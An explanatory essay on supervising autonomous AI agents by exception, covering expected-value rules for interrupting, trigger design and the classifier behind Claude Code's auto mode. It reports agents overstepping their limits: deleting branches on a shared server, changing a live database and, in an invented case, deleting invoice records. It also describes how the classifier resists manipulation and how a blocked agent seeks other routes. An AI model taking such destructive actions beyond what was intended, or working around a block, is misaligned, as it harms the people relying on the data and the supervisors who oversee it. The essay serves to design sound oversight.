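# When a Human Supervisor Should Interrupt an Autonomous AI Agent

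## Supervising an AI agent by exception

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its supervisor is the person who can stop, correct or redirect it and who is responsible for its work. Agents act faster than people can read, so many supervisors let routine work go ahead and step in only when something looks wrong. This is management by exception, a term from management theory for letting work proceed without review unless it departs from a standard set in advance.

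The hard part of supervising by exception is deciding which departures from expected behavior justify an interruption, which means halting or redirecting the agent while it is working. A supervisor who interrupts too often loses the time that the agent saves, but with too few interruptions, the supervisor may not learn about a deleted file until somebody needs it.

### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. The model by itself can only produce text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result to the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. Developers also use it to put steps in order, check outputs and set the points at which a person can give input.

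After a person gives an instruction, the agent works in a loop. The model picks an action, the harness carries it out, and the model picks the next action based on the result. The loop ends when the model responds without requesting another action. Developer documentation from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives the example of an instruction to fix the failing tests in one file. The agent runs the tests and finds three failures. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, runs the tests again, sees them pass and reports that it has finished. The person specified none of these five actions, and a larger job can involve dozens. If someone refuses an action, the model receives the refusal as a result, and the agent typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

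Suppose a company tells an agent to clean up its customer database. The agent lists the tables, counts the rows, merges duplicate customer records, and removes accounts that staff created for testing. The company wanted all of this. Then the agent deletes a table of old invoices that no program has changed for two years, a step that looks much like the forty before it. But the accountants need that table for a tax audit.

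The case is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes similar real incidents from the company's internal log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another agent tried to change the structure of a database that was in live use. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended.

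A supervisor who read everything might have caught the invoice deletion, but agents produce too much for that to be realistic. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In those sessions, each instruction led to around 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words in response. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read, and a typical session had about four instructions. The agent took about 16 actions per instruction when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of how to do the work. *Codified Context* (2026) documents a single software project in which people wrote 2,801 prompts over 70 days and agents took 16,522 turns on their own, or about 236 a day. A supervisor with several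 agents running at once has more to read.

Human oversight seems to decrease as tasks become more complex. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports some form of human involvement in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. According to Anthropic, this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps increases, though complex tasks may also come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom anyway. The study also suggests that most of the effort spent reviewing every action would be wasted. Only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model. At that rate, a run of 1,000 actions would contain eight irreversible ones that the supervisor would need to find.

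### Four ways for a person to take part

A supervisor can approve an action beforehand, answer a question from the agent, interrupt a run, or review the work afterwards. The chance of saving the invoices depends on which of these the supervisor does.

An approval request pauses the agent until the supervisor says yes or no. Developers usually set this requirement separately for each tool. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) lists the options as allowing every use of a tool, allowing it case by case, and forbidding it. The company could let the agent read any table freely and require approval for every deletion, so that the supervisor decides before the damage occurs. But the agent is idle while it waits, and the supervisor has to recognise from the request alone that these particular invoices matter.

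The agent can start the exchange itself by stopping to ask a question, such as whether anyone still uses the old invoices. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on the most complex tasks it stopped more often than users interrupted it. In about 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. Questions take little effort from the supervisor, who doesn't have to watch for the right moment to step in. They fail when the agent gives no sign of doubt, as happened with the invoices, and Anthropic concedes that its agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

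To interrupt an agent, a supervisor has to notice something while it is working. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that pressing the escape key cancels the current action, whereas a typed correction takes effect after the current actions finish and before the next step. Only the escape key, then, could stop a deletion already in progress. Experienced users interrupt more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, where a turn is the stretch of work between one human message and the agent's next stop. They also approve fewer actions by hand, and the share of sessions on full automatic approval rises with experience from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but people's reasons for interrupting have little obvious connection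 with danger. The most common were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and that the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many.

Review afterwards means reading the record of what the agent did and reversing what was wrong. This works well for files. Claude Code stores each message, action and result, and copies a file before editing it so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic warns that it cannot do the same for databases and other remote systems. A supervisor who reviewed the database job the next morning would learn that the invoices were gone but could not restore them unless the company kept its own backup.

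### The exception principle

The idea of reserving a manager's attention for unusual cases is more than a century old. In *Shop Management*, a 1903 paper published as a book in 1911, the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor described the head of a large firm "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, who initials every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business. Taylor instead recommended the "exception principle", which he said was already coming into use in some places. Under it, the manager receives only condensed reports that compare results with past averages or standards, after an assistant has gone over them and pointed out the exceptions, both especially good and especially bad. Taylor wrote that the manager could then get a full view of progress in a few minutes and would be free to think about policy and to study the character and fitness of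 the important men under him.

Bittel's *Management by exception* (1964) is a book about the principle, and its subtitle presents it as a way to systematize and simplify the manager's job. PRINCE2, a widely used project management method, applies the principle today by having project managers work within tolerances. PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by exception* explains that if the tolerance on cost is 10% and costs rise by 2%, the project manager deals with the increase without informing the board above.

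Engineers applied the principle to factories and aircraft in the 1970s, replacing Taylor's assistant with a computer. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), by the human factors researchers Dekker and Woods, quotes a 1988 formulation under which one should "leave the managers alone" as long as things go to plan. Taylor's manager got a short report on everything, with the exceptions marked, whereas the later manager hears nothing until an alarm goes off and so has less information when it does.

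The principle depends on three assumptions, and an AI agent puts pressure on all of them.

Supervising by exception requires a definable normal range. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that writers had said very little about what an exception is, and that nobody can manage by exception without a definition. He defined an exception as a significant change with an identifiable cause. That suits a cost or a defect rate, which has a past average, but it is much less clear what the average would be for deleting a table. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes that developers declare an "envelope" within which routine work proceeds, and require human review where judgment materially affects the outcome. An envelope for the database job could easily permit the agent to remove unused data, and it might then delete the invoices because they looked unused.

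Departures must also be visible. Dekker and Woods object that standard accounts of supervision assume that supervisors know what kinds of deviation to look for and that the evidence is unambiguous, and neither is likely in difficult cases. They cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could see little of what the process was doing. The supervisors often let faults grow because they were unsure whether intervening would interfere with the automatic correction. A supervisor also has to judge how well a disturbance is being handled, since an agent that hits an error and repairs it can be left alone. In the invoice case there was no error message, because the command did what it was supposed to do.

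Finally, the manager must still be able to act in time. Waiting brings better evidence, but the situation may get worse until intervention is difficult or impossible. A project usually overspends over weeks, which gives its board time to meet, but a database command may finish in under a second. An exception report about such a command is useful only if the command cannot run until the supervisor answers.

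### Management by consent

In management by consent, the machine suggests an action and carries it out only if the supervisor approves. This is the fifth level of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of supervision, which Dekker and Woods reproduce. The next two levels are close alternatives. At the sixth, the machine acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action within a limited time, and at the seventh it acts and then informs the supervisor. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) describes similar choices in coding agents, which offer approval prompts, permission modes and lists of commands that may run without approval.

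In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent, mainly because it kept them in control. Their preference moved toward management by exception when time was short, when workload was high and when the task was not critical. The first two conditions describe the supervisor of a busy agent fairly well. The third varies from one action to the next, which is a reason to mix the two methods, for example by requiring consent before the agent deletes a table but letting it read tables unless the supervisor intervenes.

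Consent is also weaker protection than it looks. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents, each containing a conflict in the air traffic controller's instruction or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and approved the machine's proposal. When the conflict was in how the automation carried out an instruction, they were most likely to miss it if the automation did more than they expected, as an overeager AI agent does. Frequent requests may also breed a habit of approving without reading. In an Anthropic test reported by the programmer Simon Willison, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

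Practice has been moving away from consent. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings still required users to approve each action. Current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a model called a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it judges risky instead of asking the user. This is close to Taylor's arrangement, with the classifier as the assistant, but it may not be exactly what users want. Of 21 experienced users of coding agents surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two preferred to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected occurred. The sample is small, but the majority's preference resembles the regular summaries Taylor had in mind.

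### Catches, misses and false alarms

Any of these arrangements will stop some harmful actions, let others through and hold up some harmless ones. A trigger is any rule, classifier or signal that raises an exception. Suppose the database job takes 1,000 actions, five of them harmful, and a trigger flags 20 for the supervisor, who stops them all. Three of the 20 are harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
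|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stopped | 3 (catches) | 17 (false alarms) | 20 |
| Went ahead | 2 (misses) | 978 | 980 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the supervisor or trigger stops, here 3 out of 5 (60%). A miss is a harmful action that goes ahead, and here there were two. A false alarm is an exception raised on a harmless action. It counts even if the supervisor reviews the action and lets it pass, because the review takes time. Of the 20 interruptions, 3 (15%) were needed.

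Engineers often report false alarms as a share of all harmless actions instead. Anthropic defines its false-positive rate this way, and for the database job it would be 17 out of 995, or 1.7%. That rate can make the trigger sound precise even though 85% of its calls to the supervisor are false alarms. The two figures differ so much because harmful actions are rare. The trigger is still much better than random selection, since 20 actions picked at random would include a harmful one only about one time in ten.

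Overall accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason. The supervisor in the table treated 981 of the 1,000 actions correctly, or 98.1%. A supervisor who stopped nothing would have scored 99.5% and caught none of the five harmful actions. The catch rate is also limited because it counts every harmful action equally. It would be 60% whether the two misses were a pair of wrongly merged customer records, which the company could probably repair in an afternoon, or included the deletion of the invoices, which would be more serious.

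## When an interruption is worth its cost

A supervisor deciding whether to interrupt has to consider both how likely an action is to go wrong and how much damage it could do. A simple rule combines the two by comparing the average loss an interruption prevents with the loss it causes.

### The rule for one action

Suppose an agent is about to take an action. The supervisor can let it go ahead, or can halt the agent, look at the action and refuse it if it seems harmful. The choice depends on four quantities:

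- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss that stopping it would avert.
- *h* is the chance that the supervisor recognises the harm after looking.
- *c* is the cost of the interruption, which includes the supervisor's time, the agent's delay and any good work stopped by mistake.

Letting the action go ahead costs *p* × *L* on average. Halting the agent costs *c* every time, and the harm still gets through when the supervisor fails to recognise it, which adds *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L*. Halting is therefore cheaper when

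*c* + *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* < *p* × *L*,

which simplifies to

*p* × *L* × *h* > *c*.

Suppose one in 1,000 database table deletions is harmful, each harmful deletion costs the company $50,000, and each check by a supervisor costs $5. Without checks, the company loses an average of $50 per deletion. A check breaks even if the supervisor recognises 10% of harmful deletions, because it then prevents an average loss of $5. At 17%, a check saves $8.50, which is $3.50 more than it costs. At 5%, it saves only $2.50, so the company loses $2.50 on each check. At the 13.6% refusal rate in Anthropic's test with paid testers, a check would save $6.80, only $1.80 more than it costs.

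A person who looks at a harmful action may not stop it, so the estimate has to include *h*. Leaving it out is an easy mistake, and would make the check seem to be worth $50, or ten times its cost. Mistaken refusals are also easy to forget. If the $5 covers only time and delay, and the supervisor wrongly refuses one harmless deletion in 100 at a cost of $200 per refusal, each check actually costs about $7.

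The value of *p* depends on what the supervisor knows. The trigger in the earlier example caught 60% of harmful actions and flagged 1.7% of harmless ones. If it had the same rates for these deletions, a flag would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 29, and the absence of a flag would lower it to about 1 in 2,500. Even the weaker supervisor would then avert $85 of losses on average by checking a flagged deletion, while the stronger one would avert only $3.46 by checking an unflagged one. Both supervisors should therefore check only the flagged deletions, even though about 97% of the flags would be false alarms.

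### How the threshold moves with risk

Dividing both sides by *L* × *h* gives the lowest chance of harm that justifies an interruption, *c* ÷ (*L* × *h*). The table shows this threshold for a $5 check and four versions of the deletion.

| Situation | Loss averted | Threshold if *h* = 0.17 | Threshold if *h* = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A reliable backup exists | $200 | 1 in 7 | 1 in 2 |
| The backup fails one time in ten | about $5,000 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 50 |
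| No backup exists | $50,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 500 |
| The table runs a live service | $5 million | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

When the possible loss is ten times as large, the threshold for interrupting is a tenth as high. A supervisor who used 1 in 500 for every action would stop the agent for many deletions that a backup could undo, and would allow deletions from the live service that were far too risky.

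*L* is the loss that stopping the action would avert, so it depends on whether the action can be reversed and may be much smaller than the value of the data. With a reliable backup, a wrong deletion costs only the $200 it takes to restore the table. If the backup fails one time in ten, the expected loss is 0.9 × $200 plus 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,180. In this example, the company would do better to arrange a reliable backup before replacing the weaker supervisor with the stronger one, because the backup divides the loss by 250, while the stronger supervisor multiplies the value of a check by 3.4.

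Risk should also affect how carefully the supervisor looks. Suppose a longer check costs $40 and catches half of harmful deletions, and one deletion in 1,000 is harmful. If a harmful deletion would lose $50,000, the longer check averts $25 on average, which is less than it costs, so the quick look is the better choice. If the loss would be $5 million, the longer check averts $2,500 and the quick look averts $850, so the longer check is worth the extra $35.

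### Investigating unexplained costs

Accountants worked out an early version of this rule for factories. When a department spent more than its standard cost, a manager had to decide whether to investigate. The difference, called a cost variance, might come from a fixable fault or from ordinary fluctuation. Managers commonly investigated any variance above 10% of the standard. Some writers proposed limits borrowed from quality control instead, but *Rules for Investigating Cost Variances* objected that these did not explicitly consider an investigation's cost or likely savings.

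Bierman, Fouraker and Jaedicke put both into a model in 1961, which Koehler (1967) described and criticised in *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*. The manager estimates the probability that a variance is not due to chance alone, multiplies it by the loss from leaving a fault uncorrected, and investigates if the result exceeds the cost of investigating. This is the rule for agents with *h* equal to 1, because in the model an investigation always finds the fault.

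In Bierman's example, a department with a budget of $10,000 spends $13,000. An investigation costs $40, and an uncorrected fault would cost about $9,000 over four years. The manager should investigate unless the probability that chance explains the overspend is at least 99.6%. That probability is 62%, so the manager investigates.

The 62% is how often chance alone would produce an overspend at least this large, given that the department is overspent. It is a mistake to treat it as the probability that chance produced this particular overspend, and a supervisor of agents could easily make the same mistake. Koehler repeats Leo McMenimen's illustration of a company where nothing ever goes wrong. Chance explains all of the company's variances, yet the calculation might give 30% for one of them. Similarly, a command that well-behaved agents issue in only one run in 1,000 may still be harmless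 nearly every time it appears.

Koehler also objected to treating the cost of an investigation as fixed. An investigator can stop after finding a fault, but has to rule out every possible cause before concluding that there is none. Supervisors may likewise need longer to show that a strange command is safe than to see that it is dangerous. Since nearly all checks are on harmless actions, *c* should reflect the time it takes to clear one.

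Later models used more of the available evidence. *Analysis of the Distribution Properties of Cost Variances* (Gribbin, 1989) explains that Dyckman's 1969 model starts with last month's probability that a process is working properly, then updates it for the new cost figure and the chance that the process has since gone wrong. Kaplan's model from the same year also accounts for investigations the manager could make later. A supervisor could update *p* during a run as Dyckman's model does, and so trust an agent less on its next deletion if it has already misread its instructions twice.

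Kaplan (1975) surveyed these models in *Significance and Investigation of Cost Variances* and sorted them by whether they used one observation or several and by whether they included costs and benefits. The more elaborate models were not always worth the effort. In a simulation by Robert Magee, Kaplan's 1969 model had the lowest total cost, but investigating every cost more than two standard deviations above the standard did nearly as well. Jacobs found no consistent winner in a 1978 field test, although models that used earlier observations did somewhat better as a group. A supervisor may therefore lose little by starting with a simple threshold, provided it allows for normal variation. The flat 10% rule, which does not allow for it, did worse than every statistical method in Koehler's test on 1,000 invented results.

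Magee (1976), in *A Simulation Analysis of Alternative Cost Variance Investigation Models*, also pointed out that a manager's choice of rule depends on how the company evaluates that manager. The same applies to people who supervise agents. A supervisor whose employer rewards only speed bears most of *c* and little of *L*, and so has a reason to interrupt less often than the employer would want.

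### Rejecting, alerting and deferring

Engineers reached a similar rule while working on a different problem. A program that recognises handwritten letters, for example, can name the letter or reject the image and leave it to a person. *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analysed what engineers now call Chow's rule, under which the program rejects an image when the probability of its best guess falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful an error is compared with a rejection. The paper's main contribution was a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Raising the threshold reduces errors but increases rejections, and a designer can use the relation to see how many more rejections it would take to remove a given number of errors.

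*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, later applied expected value to interruptions. It described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated whether the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether it acted and whether the user wanted it to. The threshold for acting is the probability at which acting and waiting have the same expected value. For example, if an unwanted interruption costs $5 and a wanted one is worth $95 overall, the threshold is 5 ÷ (5 + 95), or 5%. Koehler's objection to a fixed cost doesn't apply to this version, since an interruption can have a different cost in each outcome.

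Besides acting or doing nothing, LookOut could ask the user, so it had two probability thresholds. It did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one. A supervisor could likewise ask the agent to explain an unclear action before deciding whether to refuse it.

In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel treated an alert as more or less disruptive depending on what the user was doing, such as browsing documents or sitting in a meeting. They counted as its benefit only what the user gained by learning the information now instead of when they would have looked anyway. If an agent's mistake costs $20 an hour and the supervisor will read the log in 15 minutes, an alert saves at most $5. If the supervisor will be away for 16 hours, it could save $320. Horvitz and his colleagues also considered combining several messages into one alert,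 which may distract the user less than separate alerts.

In these models, the person who receives the case has no particular strengths or weaknesses. Learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, takes these into account. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing it in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). They included the human expert's decisions in the loss function that the system minimises, which brings in something like *h*. A system should then hand over the cases where the person is likely to do better, which may not be the ones where it is least confident. For example, an agent may be very unsure about a piece of encryption code, but a supervisor who cannot read encryption code is unlikely to help.

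Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a predictor together with the component that decides when to defer, using only samples of the expert's decisions. Later researchers extended the method to several experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) drops the assumption that the human's error rate is constant. It simulates fatigue during training by changing some of the human's answers, with a probability that depends on the person's assumed level of fatigue. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites research on fatigue in pilots, air traffic controllers and radiology residents. A supervisor's *h* may therefore be lower for the fiftieth check of the day than for the first.

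Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, applies similar reasoning to a small language model that can pass a task to a stronger one. When the small model has finished its work, it should hand over instead of submitting if its estimated chance of being right is below *q* − *γ*/*L*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *γ* is the cost of handing over and *L* is the cost of a wrong answer. If handing over costs $5 and a wrong answer costs $100, the threshold is 85% when the stronger model is right 90% of the time but only 55% when it is right 60% of the time, so an agent should consult a weak reviewer only when it seriously doubts its own answer.

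### When the numbers are uncertain

Good values for *p* and *L* are hard to get. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals and content moderation. Each model could act on its own prediction or hand the decision to a person. If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the model should hand over any decision where its chance of being right is below 75%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 201 (66%) of 304 combinations of model and condition.

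DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one of the models to work out the expected cost from an accuracy figure given in the prompt. It made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision it had not been trained on. When they removed the figure, the model made one up, and the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. This suggests that an agent can learn to apply the rule much more easily than it can learn how likely it is to be wrong. Shaikh's analysis is consistent with this, since better estimates reduce cost more than a more sophisticated decision rule does.

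People may disagree about risk even when they see the same action. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play three reviewers and label 125 agent actions. The cautious reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. This gap is weak evidence about people, but real supervisors also differ in how much risk they tolerate.

Rough bounds can be enough, because the supervisor only needs to know whether the expected saving is above or below *c*. If an edit to a file with a saved copy has at most a 1 in 20 chance of harm and costs at most $50 to undo, a check saves at most $2.50 even with a perfect supervisor, so a $5 check costs more than it saves. If deleting a live database has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of at least $1 million, and *h* is at least 0.05, a check saves at least $50. Bounds help less with the invoices. If the chance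 of harm could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a check by the stronger supervisor saves between $0.85 and $85.

A clean record narrows that range slowly. If three in every 1,000 deletions were harmful, there would still be about a 5% chance of 1,000 harmless ones in a row. At that rate, a check by the weaker supervisor averts $7.50 of harm on average and is worth making. A company that stops checking deletions after 1,000 harmless ones may therefore be stopping too soon.

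The decision to interrupt depends on *p* and *L* even if nobody estimates them. Horvitz observed that a threshold set by hand implies values for the outcomes. If a company requires a $5 check on every deletion and its supervisor has an *h* of 0.17, it is acting as if the average deletion carried an expected loss of more than $29. A manager who cannot estimate the loss directly may still be able to tell whether that figure is plausible.

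Sorting actions into risk classes is another way to handle uncertain estimates, and it is easier than a separate calculation for each action. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* gives some support. It shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and reports advantages from using a separate threshold for each class in satellite-type image data. A company could similarly set one interruption threshold for edits it can undo and a much lower one for deletions it can't.

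### Rare and very large losses

An average loss of $50,000 can combine very different harms. Suppose that 99 of every 100 harmful deletions cost $500 and the other one costs $5 million. The average is still about $50,000, but almost all of it comes from the $5 million loss, which happens once in 100,000 deletions. A company that had seen only the $500 losses would set *L* at $500 and value a check by the stronger supervisor at less than nine cents.

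The supervisor's catch rate may also differ between the two kinds of mistake. If the supervisor recognises 17% of the cheap mistakes but only 2% of the expensive ones, a check averts about $1.08 of harm, although multiplying the averages gives more than $8. If the expensive mistakes are obvious and the supervisor recognises half of them, a check averts about $25. The calculation should therefore use separate values of *p*, *L* and *h* for each kind of harm and then add the results. A catch rate measured on cheap mistakes could be badly misleading about expensive ones.

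Extreme losses create the opposite problem. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing $50 billion has the same expected cost as a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000. But nobody can tell from experience whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, and the second figure would make the expected cost a thousand times smaller. The rule would justify stopping almost any action if the imagined disaster were large enough.

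Turan ran into a milder form of this. His test set the penalty for allowing a highly dangerous action at 50 times the penalty for a false alarm, and the policy with the lowest penalty sent almost everything to the human. He acknowledges that the result depends on his choice of ratio. The policy would also be hard to sustain, since a supervisor who checks everything may tire and catch too few dangerous actions to justify the checks.

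When a mistake could cause a very large loss, limiting what the agent can do is usually better than relying on a person to notice the problem. If the agent's account has no permission to delete live tables, the company does not need to know whether the chance of a wrong deletion is one in a million or one in a billion.

### Expected value and absolute prohibitions

An expected-value rule puts a dollar value on every harm and weighs it against the cost of checking. Suppose an agent is about to send patients' medical records to an outside address, and the hospital estimates that a check would avert an expected loss of $15. If a check costs $5, the supervisor should look. On a busy day, when the supervisor's time is worth more and a check costs $20, the message goes out unexamined under the rule. Many people would say the hospital has no right to make that trade, because its duty to patients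 does not depend on how busy the supervisor is.

The $15 figure may be too low, as a defender of the rule can argue, because it leaves out the harm to patients. But if the hospital treats the loss as infinite to guarantee a check every time, it must also check any action with the slightest chance of exposing a record, including routine maintenance. A prohibition avoids this by ruling out a particular act, such as sending records to an unapproved address, without requiring the hospital to eliminate every remote chance of a leak.

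Prohibitions also have practical advantages. Software can enforce a clear one with almost no effort per action, and nobody has to estimate *p* at the moment of decision. Someone with a deadline has a reason to estimate it too low, and the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested were more often overconfident than underconfident.

A broad prohibition can stop nearly all useful work. Turan found that, to let no dangerous action through without review, his system had to send about 100% of the safe actions to the human as well. An absolute ban works best when software can reliably recognise the forbidden act, for example from a message's destination. The ban should cover the result as well as one way of reaching it, because an agent that is not allowed to delete a table might overwrite every row instead.

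The company can combine the two approaches by first deciding what the agent may never do, then applying the expected-value rule to everything else. The approaches still conflict when breaking a prohibition would prevent a greater harm. Suppose an agent is forbidden to shut down a live server and detects an attacker copying data from it. Expected value may favour shutting the server down at once. If the prohibition applies only to the agent, the agent can alert the supervisor, who is free to shut the server down, but the attacker keeps copying data until the supervisor responds.

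## Which actions should be brought to a supervisor

Deciding whether an action warrants an interruption requires estimating how likely it is to do harm, and no supervisor can do this for thousands of actions a day. An automatic trigger therefore has to sort most actions into those that need a supervisor's review and those that don't. The trigger can be based on the type of action, how unusual it is, what the user has approved before, or a second model's judgment of the action in context.

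### Fixed rules

Under a fixed rule, the agent must ask the supervisor before every action of a certain type. The type may depend on whether anyone can undo the action, where it takes effect or how much it costs. A company might require approval to delete a database table, write outside the project folder or make any purchase over $100. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, Claude Code needed permission to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, or read files outside the folder where it started.

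Fixed rules are predictable, but their categories are crude. "Shell commands" covers both listing the files in a folder and erasing them, so requiring approval for all shell commands mostly interrupts harmless work. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* gives examples of narrower rules, which require the user's approval only before the agent sends code to a shared server or opens a request to merge it.

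A narrow rule can let through a dangerous command that looks ordinary. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which programmers use to delete files they can easily rebuild. A file in the project determines what the command deletes. In one version of the example it deletes only rebuildable files, and in the other it deletes the source code and its history, but a rule that checks only the command would treat both versions the same way.

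Users also loosen rules that interrupt them too often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which let the agent run almost anything.

### Statistical limits

A statistical trigger flags whatever is unusual. The classic version is the control chart, which the statistician Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for factories making telephone equipment. An inspector plots a measurement over time and draws limits three standard deviations above and below its average. A point outside the limits suggests a specific cause worth looking for rather than ordinary variation.

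Suppose an agent changes an average of 20 files per task, with a standard deviation of 4. Limits set three standard deviations from the average are 8 and 32, so a task that changes 45 files raises an exception. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about one task in 370 will fall outside the limits by chance, or about three false alarms in 1,000 tasks. But if the company tracks 20 independent measurements for each task, about 53 of the 1,000 tasks will have at least one outside its limits by chance. A few very large jobs are also likely to skew counts of agent actions, which would produce even more false alarms.

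Control charts suit problems that show up as quantities, such as an agent repeating a failed command hundreds of times. But they need a stable process as a baseline, and an agent's work may change from writing tests in the morning to cleaning up a database in the afternoon. They are also little help when a harmful action is statistically ordinary. Deleting the invoice table, for example, adds only one to the number of deletions, which could easily stay within the chart's limits.

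Limits based on past data can also misrepresent severity. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) describes a system that repairs failing online services. It simulates each proposed repair and scores its possible damage to other services, giving more weight to those with more traffic. The system then labels the risk low, medium or high, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of scores from 50 past incidents. "High" therefore means roughly the top third of past cases, even if all 50 were mild. The system uses a more useful test to decide when to involve a person: a person reviews the repair first if the system's confidence that it can undo the repair is below a set threshold.

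### Predicting what the user would approve

A trigger can also learn from a user's earlier decisions. *Hedwig* describes a coding agent that does this with logistic regression, a simple statistical method for estimating a probability. In the evaluation, a simulated cautious user refused every change to program interfaces, data models and configuration, while a simulated permissive user approved 95% of changes. The system trained on each user's 20 decisions, replayed three times. It inferred that the permissive user preferred fewer check-ins and stopped asking that user to approve low-risk plans. It kept asking about security-sensitive files regardless of the user's preferences.

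That exception matters because approval is weak evidence that an action was safe. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a predictor that always expected approval would be right 97% of the time without ever flagging an action. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so a system might learn more from those decisions. But even a perfect predictor would repeat the user's mistakes, and 20 past decisions are unlikely to include anything like the loss of the invoices.

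### How Claude Code's auto mode works

The remaining approach is to have a second model judge actions, as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out the order in which auto mode decides:

1. Fixed rules come first. A "deny" rule blocks the action, an "ask" rule prompts the user, and an "allow" rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit almost any command.
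2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder run without review. The exceptions include changes to a few protected locations, such as Claude Code's own configuration.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and looks for another way to do the task.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool requests, apart from simple lookups. It does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. It left out the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier lacks some facts it could use. For example, if an agent cancels job "abc123"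 and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up.

Review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. Most actions pass the first stage and skip the slower review.

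A clear instruction from the user overrides most of the classifier's rules. The instruction has to describe the specific action, so "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting a project's shared history, but an explicit request to overwrite it does. Current rules block the agent from deleting stored resources that it did not create in the session and the user did not name. This would protect the invoice table if the classifier applied the rule correctly.

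The classifier should never let the agent send code or secrets to an unapproved outside destination, whatever the user says. To do that, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies can add their own prohibitions, but Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen, because it takes effect before the classifier runs. A prohibition that the user only states in conversation is less secure because it can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation.

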